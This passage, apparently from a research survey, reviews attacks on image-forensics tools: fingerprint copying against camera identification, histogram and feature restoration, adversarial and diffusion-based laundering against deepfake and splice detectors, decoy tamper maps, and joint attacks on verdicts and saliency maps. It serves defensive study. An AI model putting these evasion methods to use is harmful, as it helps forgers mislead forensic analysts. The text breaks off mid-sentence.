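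The factor $\mu$ corrects for the content of the two pictures, and $Q$, which is at most 1, is the quality of Alice's estimate. If both pictures correlate with the fingerprint at 0.1 and the correction is 1, they should correlate with each other at about 0.01. A clearly higher value means they also share random noise, which suggests that Eve used $I$. The formula is approximate, so Alice calibrates it on photographs that Eve cannot have used.

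The researchers planted fingerprints in six pictures and calibrated the test on 669 photographs the attacker had not used, with a false alarm rate of 0.1%. When the attacker had used 20 photographs, the test identified all of them for every forged picture. With 50, it identified between 60% and 100% of them, depending on the picture, and with 100, between 20% and 76%. The worst results came from a picture with an overexposed sky, where saturated pixels carry no fingerprint.

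These percentages are shares of the stolen photographs, and they understate the strength of Alice's case because she doesn't have to find them all. If she identifies 20 out of 100 with a test that wrongly flags one innocent photograph in a thousand, she has good evidence of a forgery. She can also combine weak results by testing photographs together. For one picture, testing photographs individually identified 48% of 100 stolen ones. When Alice drew 40 photographs at random from 100 stolen and 100 innocent ones and tested them together, she detected the forgery about 99% of the time.

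In a second version of the test, Alice needs none of the stolen photographs. If Eve plants the same fake fingerprint in two pictures, both contain the same leftover noise, and Alice can run the test on the pair. When Eve made the fingerprint from 100 stolen photographs, the test still detected between 40% and 85% of such pairs.

### Fooling the fingerprint test and the triangle test together

Eve now has two tests to pass. A stronger fake fingerprint makes the picture look more like Alice's, which helps with one test, but it also carries more of the leftover noise, which hurts with the other. Marra, Roli and colleagues (2014), in *Attacking the triangle test in sensor-based camera identification*, reported a significant improvement in the attacker's success. Li, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Anti-Forensics of Camera Identification and the Triangle Test by Improved Fingerprint-Copy Attack*,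 measured both effects.

Their attack divides the picture into small blocks and estimates the fingerprint for each block separately, using a few stolen photographs chosen at random. Each photograph then leaves its noise in scattered blocks instead of across the whole picture. The attacker cannot know how strong the true fingerprint should be, so the method sets the strength by picture quality. The following results are for 300 forged pictures from a camera of the same model as Alice's. The attacker had 100 stolen photographs and used 10 per block.

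| Attack | Quality after planting | Forged pictures that pass as Alice's | Stolen photographs identified by the triangle test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fingerprint for the whole picture | 50 dB | 100% | 92.1% |
| One fingerprint for the whole picture | 55 dB | 100% | 63.8% |
| Separate estimate for each block | 50 dB | 100% | 54.2% |
| Separate estimate for each block | 55 dB | 94.3% | 12.0% |

Going from 50 to 55 decibels makes the planted noise a little over 40% weaker. With the block method, Eve then loses about 6% of her forged pictures on the first test, but the triangle test catches more than three quarters fewer forgeries. She lost more with one of the other cameras, a Canon, where only about 80% of the weaker forgeries passed as Alice's.

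The 12% in the last row is still a risk for Eve, because it means the individual test flagged 12 of her 100 stolen photographs, when chance would flag about one innocent photograph in a thousand. With 300 stolen photographs the share fell below 1%, or two or three photographs, and Li and colleagues reasonably call the individual test almost useless there. The pooled test still caught up to 88% of the forgeries made at 50 decibels from 200 or more photographs in the best case for Alice, when she tested exactly the set of photographs that Eve had used.

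*Countering the pooled triangle test for PRNU-based camera identification* (Barni, Nakano-Miyatake and colleagues, 2018) describes an attack that greatly reduced the accuracy of the pooled test as well. For the defender, *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game* proposes a test that needs no archive of Alice's photographs. It measures the overall noise level, which rises when someone plants a fingerprint.

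Another defence uses the part of a sensor's noise pattern that JPEG compression destroys. In *Fragile Sensor Fingerprint Camera Identification* (Quiring and Kirchner, 2015), Alice has a camera that can save raw files, but she has only ever published JPEGs. She can measure this part of the pattern from her private raw files, but Eve cannot copy it from the public pictures. If Eve presents a forgery as one of Alice's raw files, this fragile part of the fingerprint should be missing. *Security and Applicability of Fragile Camera Fingerprints* (2019) tested the defence against practical copying attacks and found it powerful in combination with the triangle test.

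### Why one matched statistic does not settle the matter

Böhme and Kirchner's notion of an ε-reliable attack, which keeps the Kullback–Leibler divergence between imitated and forged images to at most ε, explains why each repair could succeed against its target and then fail against the next test. The definition covers whole images. A forensic test reduces each image to some statistic $f$, and this can only lose information:

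$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_0, P_1) \;\ge\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(P_0), f(P_1)\big)$$

On the right, $f(P_0)$ and $f(P_1)$ are the distributions of the statistic for the two kinds of images. If the forger matches the statistic perfectly, the right side is zero. The inequality then reduces to the left side being at least zero, which is always true, so matching one statistic puts no upper limit on ε.

A toy example shows how large the gap can be. Suppose an authentic image consists of pairs of neighbouring pixels, each black or white with equal probability, and the two pixels in a pair always match. The forger also makes half the pixels black on average, but chooses each one independently. The expected share of black pixels is the same for both kinds of image, so a histogram test has almost nothing to work with. Yet for a single pair, the divergence is

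$$2 \cdot \tfrac12 \log_2 \frac{1/2}{1/4} = 1 \text{ bit}$$

and it grows by one bit with every further pair.

The divergence also limits how well any analyst can detect forgeries. A test that never labels an honest image as forged must miss at least a share $2^{-\varepsilon}$ of the forgeries, where ε is the divergence in bits. In the toy example, the obvious test labels an image as forged if any pair fails to match. It misses half the forgeries with one pair and one in 1,024 with ten pairs, and both rates equal the limit. The JPEG repair has a similar weakness because it adds noise to each coefficient independently.

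### Copying a histogram without knowing the detector

A *targeted* attack exploits the weaknesses of one detector, while a *universal* attack is meant to preserve or correct as many statistics as possible, so that the forged image also passes tests the forger has never seen. Böhme and Kirchner warn that a forger can't usually build a universal attack by running all the known targeted ones in turn, because they interfere with each other. For example, the median filter they used as the sample manipulation in their demonstration of the demosaicing repair wiped out the demosaicing pattern. The attacks on resampling and on JPEG block edges both use median filters, so an image treated with either could fail a demosaicing test that the original photograph would have passed.

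Attackers can, however, counter a whole family of tests at once. In *A universal technique to hide traces of histogram-based manipulations* (2012), Barni, Fontani and Tondi introduced a method against histogram tests. It assumed only that the analyst uses *first-order statistics*, which count how often each value occurs and ignore where. Their 2013 paper, *A Universal Attack Against Histogram-Based Image Forensics*, describes the method as an optimisation problem. The attack makes the image's histogram practically identical to that of an untouched photograph, rather than fitting it to a formula such as the Laplace curve, while keeping the picture as close as possible to what the forger wants to show. It worked against detectors of both contrast enhancement and splicing, which means pasting parts of different photographs together. *Universal Counterforensics of Multiple Compressed JPEG Images*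 (Barni, Tondi and Fontani, 2014) applied the same approach to the histograms of JPEG coefficients and removed the traces of double and triple compression.

An unedited photograph's histogram has no telltale gaps, so a first-order test has nothing to find. Defenders responded by no longer relying on histograms. *Second-Order Statistics Analysis to Cope With Contrast Enhancement Counter-Forensics* (De Rosa, Fontani and colleagues, 2015) uses statistics of pairs of values, which a forger does not correct by repairing only the histogram. This is the same step as checking for matching pairs in the toy example.

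But an attacker can optimise second-order statistics too. *Countering Universal Image Tampering Detection with Histogram Restoration* (2012) had already described an attack on a leading splicing detector whose features measure how often one coefficient value follows another. The attack changed the coefficients of the spliced picture until its features were close to those of a similar authentic picture, with little loss of quality.

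### The source identification game

*The Source Identification Game* (Mauro Barni and Benedetta Tondi, 2013) uses a game-theory model to work out how much an attacker must change an image to defeat every histogram test. The model has two sources, which could be two cameras, or untouched and edited images. Source $X$ produces samples with distribution $P_X$, and source $Y$ with distribution $P_Y$. The attacker takes $n$ samples from $Y$ and tries to pass them off as coming from $X$, changing them by at most $L$ per sample on average. The defender sees only the histogram $P$ of the result. As $n$ grows, the defender's false alarm rate must fall at least as fast as $2^{-\lambda n}$, for some fixed $\lambda$.

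The defender's best rule is to accept the sequence as coming from $X$ if

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P, P_X) < \lambda$$

apart from a small correction that vanishes for long sequences. This is a *dominant* strategy, meaning that it is best whatever the attacker does. The attacker can work this out as well, so the best reply is to make the same divergence as small as the limit $L$ allows. Neither side gains anything by keeping its method secret.

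Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, then asked what happens if the defender accepts any λ above zero, however small. The outcome depends on one number, which they call the *security margin*:

$$\mathrm{SM}(P_Y, P_X) = \min_{S} \sum_{i,j} S(i,j)\, d(i,j)$$

Here $S(i,j)$ is the share of samples that the attacker changes from value $i$ to value $j$, and $d(i,j)$ is the distortion caused by that change. The minimum runs over every plan that turns the histogram $P_Y$ into $P_X$. It is called the *earth mover distance*, after the least work needed to reshape one pile of earth into another. If the margin is greater than $L$, the defender can make both kinds of error as rare as desired by taking enough samples. If it is $L$ or less, no histogram test can reliably separate the sources.

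Suppose that samples are black or white, that 60% of the samples from $X$ are white but only 50% of those from $Y$, and that each flipped sample counts as 1 unit of damage. The attacker can make $Y$ match $X$ with the least damage by turning 10% of all samples from $Y$ from black to white, so the security margin is 0.1. Random noise that flips 10% of the samples changes equally many in each direction, so the share of white stays at 50% and the defender can still tell the sources apart. A test may therefore be robust to a given amount of random damage but insecure against an attacker who does the same amount deliberately.

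Real players don't know the exact distributions. *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data* (2013) analyses a version of the game in which the players know the normal source only from examples. This version favours the attacker more, but Barni and Tondi prove that the security margin is unchanged when both players have the same examples. They also extend the analysis to a limit on the largest change to any single sample, the kind of limit a perturbation budget sets.

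The theorems assume that samples are independent and that the defender looks only at first-order statistics. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph depend heavily on each other, so a defender who uses those dependencies may detect an attack that would succeed in the game.

### Are more tools harder to fool together?

Popescu and Farid, whose resampling detector was one of the first tools in the field, conjectured that as the number of tools grew, forgers would find it harder to foil them all at once. Böhme and Kirchner quote the conjecture and add that researchers still have to support it with facts and measure how hard foiling them all becomes.

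Adding a test at a fixed threshold can only shrink the forger's options, because an image that passes ten tests also passes any nine of them. However, extra tests also add false alarms. If ten independent tests each flag 1% of genuine images, together they flag 9.6%. To bring the total back to 1%, the analyst has to loosen each test until it flags only about 0.1% of genuine images, which makes each one easier for the forger to pass.

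A forger's chance of passing several tests equals the product of the pass rates only if failures on the tests are independent. If 90% of forged images pass one test and 90% pass another, independence gives $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, so 81% pass both. If the same 10% of images fail both tests, 90% pass both, and if no image fails both, only 80% do. With ten such tests, the independent estimate is 35%, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 90%. Failures in forensics may well cluster, since a picture with a large overexposed area, for example, is difficult for any test based on sensor noise.

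Even a correct calculation of this kind describes only forged images that already exist, and a forger who knows about the second test will make different ones. *Joint optimisation* means searching for a single image that passes all the tests, and its success rate can't be calculated from the pass rates of attacks aimed at one test at a time. It could be lower than the product of those rates if repairing one trace always damages another, or higher if one change repairs both.

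A little geometry shows what decides the cost. Suppose that the changes are small enough for each test's score to respond in proportion, and that the forger must raise two scores by one unit each. Either score alone would take a change of size 1. If ρ is the cosine of the angle between the directions that raise the two scores fastest, the smallest change that raises both has size

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

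When the directions are unrelated (ρ = 0), the second test makes the required change 41% larger. When they are nearly the same (ρ = 0.9), it adds only 3%. When they are nearly opposite (ρ = −0.9), the forger needs a change about 4.5 times as large as for a single test. Whether the tests conflict therefore matters more than how many there are. Ten unrelated tests require a change only about 3.2 times as large as a single test does, because the size grows with the square root of their number.

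The published attacks fit this picture reasonably well. Eve's two tests place conflicting demands on the strength of the fingerprint, and the attack by Li and colleagues made progress by changing how the noise was spread instead of only reducing it. In JPEG forensics, attackers found changes that satisfied several tests at once. *JPEG anti-forensics using non-parametric DCT quantization noise estimation and natural image statistics* minimises a single objective, which combines terms for the forensic tests with a statistical model of natural images. The resulting pictures passed the existing detectors, so combining detectors did not stop an attacker who could include them all in one objective. The pictures also had higher visual quality than those from earlier attacks.

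The forger may not even need the formula. Iuliani and colleagues treat the detector as a black box that returns the value of a feature $f$. They choose an authentic picture $y$ and alter the forged picture to reduce the distance

$$\Phi(z) = |f(z) - f(y)|$$

with a limit on the change to each pixel. To find the direction to move in, they estimate the gradient numerically, which takes roughly one query per pixel, so they work on blocks of the picture separately and then correct the error that arises when they join the blocks. They applied the method to demosaicing, sensor noise and JPEG traces, one feature at a time. A forger could add several such distances into one sum, although their experiments don't show how well that would work.

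Böhme and Kirchner recommended that analysts combine several measurements, but "not many", in one model, and use machine learning if there were too many to manage. They found it reassuring that, as of 2012, nobody had published an attack on forensic tools that use machine learning.

An explanation-based check adds a test of this kind to the detector's verdict. The two are unlikely to fail independently, because both depend on the same pixels and the same network. The share of ordinary attacks that get past the check is also a poor guide to how often attacks designed to fool both would succeed. Their success depends more on whether the changes that produce a "real" verdict conflict with those that produce a normal-looking explanation map.

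The triangle test also worked because Alice had clean photographs from her own camera that Eve did not have. A defender who checks saliency maps may have no such private evidence. If the attacker has the whole detector and the check, the defender has none unless part of the system stays secret or changes at random, as in the random choice of features that Chen and colleagues proposed.

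## Attacks on learned forensic detectors and on the tamper maps they draw

An attacker can attack a trained detector without knowing what trace it has learned, by computing the detector's gradient, which shows which pixels to change and in which direction. Hiding JPEG compression, by contrast, required a forger to know that the coefficients of a natural photograph follow a Laplace distribution.

A detector that just adds up weighted pixel values shows how much this helps. Suppose it scores a patch of 128 by 128 pixels (16,384 in all), and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. Brightening each pixel that has a positive weight by one step, and darkening each of the others by one step, raises the score by about 16.4. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by about 0.13. A viewer wouldn't notice either change, but the directed one has 128 times the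 effect on the score.

In 2012, Böhme and Kirchner found the lack of published attacks on machine-learning forensics reassuring. They gave the example of a tool that identifies which camera model took a picture. The first attacks targeted classifiers that still relied on hand-designed features, but by 2017 *A Counter-Forensic Method* had described an attack on neural networks that identify camera models.

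### Restoring a feature vector

Many of these classifiers were *support vector machines* (SVMs), which learn a boundary between two classes of feature vectors. Most of the earlier systems used features that were very specific to the problem at hand, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Techniques in Adversarial Image Forensics* (Nowroozi, Dehghantanha and colleagues, 2020).

One general-purpose set is called SPAM features. The software filters out most of the visible scene, leaving a fine residual. It rounds each residual value to one of five levels and counts how often each combination of four neighbouring values occurs. The result is a histogram of the 5⁴ = 625 possible combinations, which most edits disturb.

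Gragnaniello, Marra and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against CNN-based Image Forgery Detectors*, write the attack on such a detector as

$$\hat{X} = \arg\min_X\ \psi\big(f(X), f_{\text{prist}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(X, X_0) < T$$

Here $X_0$ is the forged picture, $f_{\text{prist}}$ is the feature vector of the picture before the edit, ψ measures the distance between feature vectors, φ measures the distance between images, and $T$ limits how much the attack may distort the picture. The attack resembles the one by Iuliani and colleagues, except that it must match a whole vector instead of one number.

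The forger needs only the features for this, not the SVM. Marra, Poggi and colleagues described an early version in 2015 in *Counter-forensics in machine learning based forgery detection*. They altered the tiny patterns in forged images, and the attack worked best when the attacker knew the detector well.

A forger who has the SVM can save time by aiming for the nearest feature vector on the other side of its decision boundary. But as Gragnaniello and colleagues point out, an image that only just crosses one detector's boundary may still be caught by another detector.

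Both versions are awkward because rounding and counting prevent the forger from working backwards from a desired histogram to a set of pixels. One algorithm made local changes and recomputed the features after each one, which was effective but slow. *A gradient-based pixel-domain attack against SVM detection of global image manipulations* (Chen, Tondi and colleagues, 2017) avoided the problem by estimating how the SVM's output responds to each pixel and changing the pixels directly. The attack was tested on detectors of median filtering and of two kinds of contrast adjustment, and it caused a wrong decision in every case.

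The PSNR in those tests ranged from 50 to 70 decibels. At 70 decibels, the damage is equivalent to changing about one pixel in 150 by a single brightness step, far less than the hand-designed repair for resampling caused.

### Crossing the boundary of a neural network

Neural networks made the attack easier still, because one backward pass computes their gradient without any estimating. Gragnaniello and colleagues tested four detectors on small patches from nine cameras, with four kinds of editing at two strengths each. They attacked with a single gradient-sign step that changed every pixel by one brightness level, giving a PSNR of 48 decibels. For each of the eight edits, one small network caught at least 90% of the edited patches before the attack and at most 0.02% after an attack that used its own gradient.

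The same pictures gave very different results on the other detectors. For patches that had gone through a strong median filter, the SPAM detector still caught 99%, and another small network caught nearly 100%. Gragnaniello and colleagues concluded that, at least for median filtering, the noise exploited a weakness of one network and did not restore the features of an untouched picture.

They then tried an attack that does aim to restore the picture. It uses a *generative adversarial network* (GAN), in which one network repairs the filtered picture while a second learns to tell repaired pictures from untouched ones. With a strong enough second network, all four detectors caught fewer than 50% of the same median-filtered patches. The difference between the two attacks matters for a check that reads a saliency map, because a picture that has barely crossed the decision boundary may have quite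 abnormal features inside the detector, and some maps display those features.

Rounding is also a practical obstacle for attackers. An image file stores brightness as whole numbers, so a change of 0.3 at a pixel disappears when the attacker saves the picture. Tondi (2018), in *Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors*, found that rounding tends to cancel the small perturbations of existing methods, and designed an attack that survives it with very little distortion.

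### Carlini and Farid's five attacks

Hany Farid, who had helped develop the resampling detector, and Nicholas Carlini attacked a leading detector of generated images in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (2020). The detector had been trained on the output of only one generator but worked on almost all the others that existed at the time.

They measured its performance by the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real image, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The classifier started at about 0.95. Four of the five attacks assumed full access to it:

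- One looked for the smallest change that would flip the verdict on each image.
- Another could change only the lowest bit of each pixel, which is a change of one brightness step. The AUC fell to 0.0005.
- A third left 99% of the image alone and altered a patch covering the remaining 1%. The AUC fell to 0.08.
- The fourth did not touch the pixels. It added one fixed noise pattern to the numbers from which the generator draws a face, and the AUC fell to 0.17.

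The fifth attack, made without access to the classifier, brought the AUC down to 0.22.

An AUC of 0.0005 means that the detector scored an attacked fake as more suspicious than a real photograph in only one of every 2,000 pairs. Like the synthetic demosaicing patterns, the fakes had become too convincing. A second threshold that flags images with unusually low suspicion scores could catch some of them, unless the attacker stops before the scores fall that far.

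The attack through the generator poses a different problem for an explanation-based check. The attacker does not alter the picture after generating it, so it contains no added perturbation. The check would have to detect an unusual fake instead of a tampered one.

These results are for detectors from 2020, but the weakness has persisted. In 2025, Tsigos and colleagues misled a newer detector using only queries, and an attacker with full access can do everything a querying attacker can.

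### Matching the statistics of natural images

Hou, Guo and colleagues (2023) presented StatAttack, the closest descendant of classic anti-forensics, in *Evading DeepFake Detectors via Adversarial Statistical Consistency*. They started from three known differences between natural images and GAN-generated ones. Some GANs never produce very bright or very dark areas, many produce too much fine detail, measured as energy at high frequencies, and some leave regular spots in the frequency spectrum.

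For each difference there is an ordinary kind of image damage that reduces it. Local changes of exposure fill in the missing brightness values, blur removes excess detail, and noise breaks up the regular spots. StatAttack applies them to a fake $X$ in this order:

$$P_\theta(X) = P_{\text{noise}}\big(P_{\text{blur}}(P_{\text{exposure}}(X))\big)$$

The parameters θ vary across the image. For example, each pixel has its own blur strength, and the attack adjusts all of them by gradient descent.

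What sets StatAttack apart from PGD is the loss. PGD works on one image at a time and tries to change its label. StatAttack takes a batch of fakes and a batch of natural images, and tries to make their features inside the detector follow the same distribution. It measures the gap by the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), whose square is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(u,u') + \mathbb{E}\,k(v,v') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(u,v)$$

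Here $u$ and $u'$ are the features of two attacked fakes, $v$ and $v'$ are those of two natural images, and $k$ is a measure of similarity. If a fake resembles a natural image as much as fakes resemble each other and natural images resemble each other, the terms cancel. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \mathrm{MMD}\big(P_\theta(\text{fakes}), \text{natural images}\big) + S(\theta)$$

with a limit on the size of the noise. The term $S$ keeps the exposure from changing abruptly between neighbouring pixels.

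Hou and colleagues checked that the MMD follows the visible statistics by blurring a set of fakes more and more strongly. The MMD fell as the excess of fine detail shrank.

StatAttack was tested on face swaps and the output of three GANs, against six detectors that were over 91% accurate without an attack. With full access to the four detectors that use pixels, it changed the verdict on 96 to 100% of fakes, about the same as the best ordinary gradient attacks. The other two detectors use the frequency spectrum. Against one of them, StatAttack succeeded on 85 to 95% of fakes, depending on the dataset, compared with 52 to 71% for the gradient attack PGD. StatAttack also transferred better to detectors it had not been built on. Its images scored about the same as those from the other attacks on an automatic measure of image quality.

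This attack has the same aim as Böhme and Kirchner's ε-reliable attack, but it works on the detector's learned features instead of whole images. Like repairing a histogram, it guarantees nothing about image properties that those features don't capture.

For saliency maps, what the features leave out is easy to identify. Hou and colleagues match the output of the layer that averages each feature map over the whole picture. In a network like ResNet50, one of their targets, the logit is a weighted sum of those averages plus a constant:

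$$S = \sum_k W_k\,\overline{A^k} + c$$

Before its ReLU step, Grad-CAM distributes this sum over the grid, so the cells add up to $S - c$. Matching the averages gives the fakes the right total but does not determine how that total is distributed among the cells. A StatAttack image could therefore have natural features by this measure and still produce a Grad-CAM map that highlights an unusual part of the face. The experiments measured only verdicts and image quality, so how often this happens is unknown.

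### Washing the traces out

A forger can also attack without using the detector. In *Adversarial Multimedia Forensics*, Barni, Stamm and Tondi (2018) use the term "laundering" for attacks that process a picture with ordinary tools, such as compression or filtering, to try to erase whatever a detector might look for. These attacks used to be crude, but diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, have made them much better.

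Tailanián, Gardella and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion models meet image counter-forensics*, borrowed the method from a defence. Other researchers had used diffusion models to clean adversarial perturbations out of images before classifying them. Tailanián and colleagues cleaned forged photographs in the same way. They first add noise to the forged picture $x_0$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon$$

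Here ϵ is random noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks as the number of steps $t$ grows. The attack adds noise for 40 steps, enough to hide the faint traces but leave the scene intact, and then runs the model backwards to remove the noise. The model was trained on untouched photographs, so it fills in fine detail that looks like theirs. A second version steers each backward step towards the forged picture to keep the result close to it.

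Using 40 steps is a compromise, since too few leave the traces in place and too many change what the picture shows. The method works because the inequality for forensic tests also holds for random processing. If the same procedure runs on authentic and forged pictures, the divergence between the two groups cannot grow, and added noise normally makes it smaller. But this applies only when both groups have been washed. A photograph straight from a camera has not been through a diffusion model, so an analyst could look for traces of the washing, as others looked for Stamm and Liu's noise.

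The researchers ran existing forensic tools on the images before and after the attack. They scored each tamper map by *intersection over union*, the area that both the map and the true edit cover divided by the area that either covers. On one dataset, the score of ZERO, which looks for inconsistencies in the JPEG grid, dropped from 0.50 to almost 0. TruFor, a neural network that combines the picture with a learned noise residual, dropped from 0.34 to 0.05. A standard denoising program lowered TruFor's score on that dataset nearly as much, to 0.08.

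TruFor's score fell less, from 0.38 to 0.24, on a dataset of copy-move forgeries, where the forger duplicates part of the same picture. The copied part comes from the same camera and has the same compression history, so TruFor was probably relying less on the traces that washing removes.

Even simpler processing can evade a detector. Tahir and Bal (2024), in *Deep Image Restoration for Image Anti-Forensics*, damaged each picture slightly and then repaired the damage, without using any detector's gradients. In a test on 100 spliced and 100 authentic photographs, TruFor recognised 95% of the splices before processing and 20% after a blur followed by a sharpening filter. It flagged none of the authentic photographs that had been through the same filters.

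JPEG compression followed by a neural network that removes compression artefacts had a different effect. TruFor still flagged 61% of the splices, but its overall accuracy of 56.5% implies that it also flagged 48% of the authentic pictures. This also helps the forger, because a tool that flags about half of all genuine pictures is nearly as useless as one that misses most forgeries.

### Pointing the tamper map at a decoy

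All of these attacks are meant to make a detector report no tampering. An attacker may instead want it to flag the wrong region, and the clearest tests of whether this is possible have used tamper maps.

Rozsa, Zhong and Boult (2020), in *Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning-Based Splice Localization*, were the first to study how well neural networks that draw tamper maps withstand attack. They altered a spliced picture to move the features of all its patches towards a single value typical of authentic patches, so that the pasted part no longer stood out. Boato, De Natale and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial mimicry attacks against image splicing forensics*, extended this to two target values, which hides the real splice and makes the tool detect one where there is none.

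The attacked tools work in stages. A neural network $F$ turns each patch of the picture into a feature vector. The software then processes and clusters these vectors to find patches that do not fit in with the rest. This produces a heatmap of scores, and a threshold turns it into a tamper map. The attacker knows only $F$, which is a fairly strong limit because some of the later stages may have no gradient at all.

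The attacker begins by drawing the tamper map that the analyst should see. Each patch $x_i$ then gets a target: $t_p$ ("pristine") if it lies outside the decoy, including the patches of the real splice, and $t_f$ ("forged") if it lies inside. The loss for a patch is its distance from the target:

$$L_i = \tfrac12\,\big\lVert t(x_i) - F(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

The attack computes the gradient of this loss for every patch, puts the gradients together into one image-sized array $G$, and takes a step:

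$$X^{(k)} = X^{(k-1)} - \alpha\,\frac{G^{(k)}}{\lVert G^{(k)}\rVert_\infty}$$

Dividing by the largest entry of $G$ limits each pixel's change to α per step. Boato and colleagues ran 50 steps with α = 5.

The two targets depend on the tool. Noiseprint extracts a noise residual that should be similar for patches from the same camera and the same position in the frame. Its $t_p$ is a residual of all zeros, and its $t_f$ is five times the average residual of the real splice. EXIF-SC compares patches by learned features that should agree if the photographs have the same metadata, such as camera settings. Its $t_p$ is ten times the average feature vector of the authentic patches, and its $t_f$ is the same vector with its sign reversed.

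These targets are deliberately exaggerated so that the clustering separates the decoy cleanly. No real camera has a residual of all zeros, so an analyst who checked the features as well as the map might have reason to be suspicious.

The researchers used 180 spliced pictures from the Columbia dataset and 100 larger ones from DSO-1. The decoys were shapes covering about 2% of the picture, away from the real splice. The AUC in the following table is the probability that a pixel inside the named area has a higher score in the heatmap than a pixel outside it.

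| Tool and dataset | Real splice, before | Real splice, after | Decoy, before | Decoy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noiseprint, Columbia | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Noiseprint, DSO-1 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| EXIF-SC, Columbia | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.98 |
| EXIF-SC, DSO-1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.93 |

After the attack, both tools pick out the decoy better than they picked out the real splice before it. An AUC of 0.68 for the real splice is still above chance, but an analyst can do little with what remains. Even at the best threshold for the real splice, which only someone who already knows where the splice is could choose, the map covers at least 85% of the splice but also at least half of the untouched background.

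The attack by Rozsa and colleagues hid the splice less well in all four cases. Against Noiseprint on DSO-1, for example, it left an AUC of 0.83. However, the method limits each step but not the total change, and all the performance metrics describe the heatmap. The results therefore don't show how small a perturbation budget would be enough.

The attacker controlled the tamper map without modelling it, by controlling the features that went into it. Class activation maps also come from features inside a network, so the same approach might work on them.

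The tamper map was easier to manipulate than a saliency map would be for two other reasons. First, $F$ processes patches separately, so the attack could give each patch its own target. A deepfake detector scores the whole face at once, and its saliency map depends on how that score responds to each pixel. Second, the attack only had to control the tamper map, whereas a joint attack has to control both the saliency map and the verdict.

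Boato and colleagues did have to meet a second condition when they attacked both tools in turn. An attack on one tool had little effect on the other, which suggests that the two rely on largely different traces. By the geometry of combined tests, fooling both should then be somewhat harder than fooling one, but not several times as hard. When the researchers attacked EXIF-SC first, both maps showed the decoy about as clearly as after separate attacks, with AUCs between 0.93 and 1.00. When they attacked Noiseprint first, both maps still showed the decoy, but on DSO-1 Noiseprint recovered part of its ability to find the real splice, with an AUC of 0.77 instead of 0.68. A stronger target for Noiseprint reduced this effect.

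## How a saliency map can be steered while the verdict is changed

Suppose a detector looks at only two pixels, $a$ and $b$, and calls the image fake if the score $2a - b$ is positive. An image with $(a, b) = (1, 1)$ scores 1, so the verdict is "fake". If an attacker darkens the first pixel and brightens the second by 0.5 each, the pixels become $(0.5, 1.5)$, the score falls to −0.5, and the verdict changes to "real".

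The gradient map is $(2, -1)$ for both images, because a linear formula has the same slope everywhere, so a check based on this map cannot detect the attack. The input-times-gradient map changes from $(2, -1)$ to $(1, -1.5)$. It has to change when the verdict does, because its entries add up to the score. But an unattacked image with pixel values 0.5 and 1.5 would have the same map as the attacked one.

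Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, point out that the gradient map of any linear model is independent of the image, so no attack can change it. A deepfake detector is not linear, and its gradient map varies from image to image. This variation makes the map useful for checking the detector, but it also lets an attacker control the map by altering the image.

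### One objective for the verdict and the map

The best-known joint attack is ADV², which Xinyang Zhang and five colleagues introduced in 2018 in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*. The attacker chooses a wrong label $t$ and a target map $M^*$, and then looks for an image $x$ close to the original $x_0$ that produces both:

$$\min_x\; -\log p_t(x) + \lambda\,\lVert M(x) - M^*\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert x - x_0\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

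Here $p_t(x)$ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong label, $M(x)$ is the saliency map of the altered image, and ε is the perturbation budget. The weight λ balances the two terms. If λ is too small, the attack flips the verdict without preserving the map, and if it is too large, the attack preserves the map but may never flip the verdict.

The balance also shifts during the attack. The verdict term is 0.69 when the wrong label has a probability of 50%, but only 0.01 at 99%. Once the network is confident in the wrong label, most of the remaining reduction in the loss can come only from changing the map.

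ADV² minimises the sum with the same signed steps as PGD. Zhang's group found it faster to run 400 steps of the ordinary attack before adding the map term. For gradient maps they also softened the target label slightly, because the loss is flat when the network is completely certain, which leaves the attack no gradient to follow.

In the main experiments, $M^*$ was the map of the unaltered image. Someone attacking a deepfake detector might prefer the map of a genuine face, and the formula allows either. If a trained classifier checks the map, the attacker does not need to match a particular $M^*$, because any map that the classifier accepts will do.

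### Why ReLU networks hide the way

To lower the map term, the attacker needs to know how the map changes with each pixel. A gradient map is already a first derivative, so this requires a second derivative. Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output $\max(z, 0)$ and have a slope of 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones. Such a network is made up of linear pieces, and within each piece it behaves like the two-pixel detector. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the prediction as piecewise linear and the attribution as piecewise constant. The second derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere.

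Adding one such unit to the two-pixel detector shows the problem:

$$S = 2a - b + \mathrm{ReLU}(a - 0.6)$$

The gradient map is $(3, -1)$ when $a$ is above 0.6 and $(2, -1)$ when it is below. The attack that moved the image from $(1, 1)$ to $(0.5, 1.5)$ still flips the verdict, but now it also changes the map. A more careful attacker could move the image to $(0.61, 1.3)$, where the score is −0.07, so the verdict is "real", and the map is still $(3, -1)$. However, the derivative of the map is zero on both sides of 0.6, so it doesn't indicate that the boundary is near.

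The solution is to replace the sharp corner with a smooth curve while searching. ADV² substitutes the following function for the slope of each ReLU, with $\tau = 10^{-4}$:

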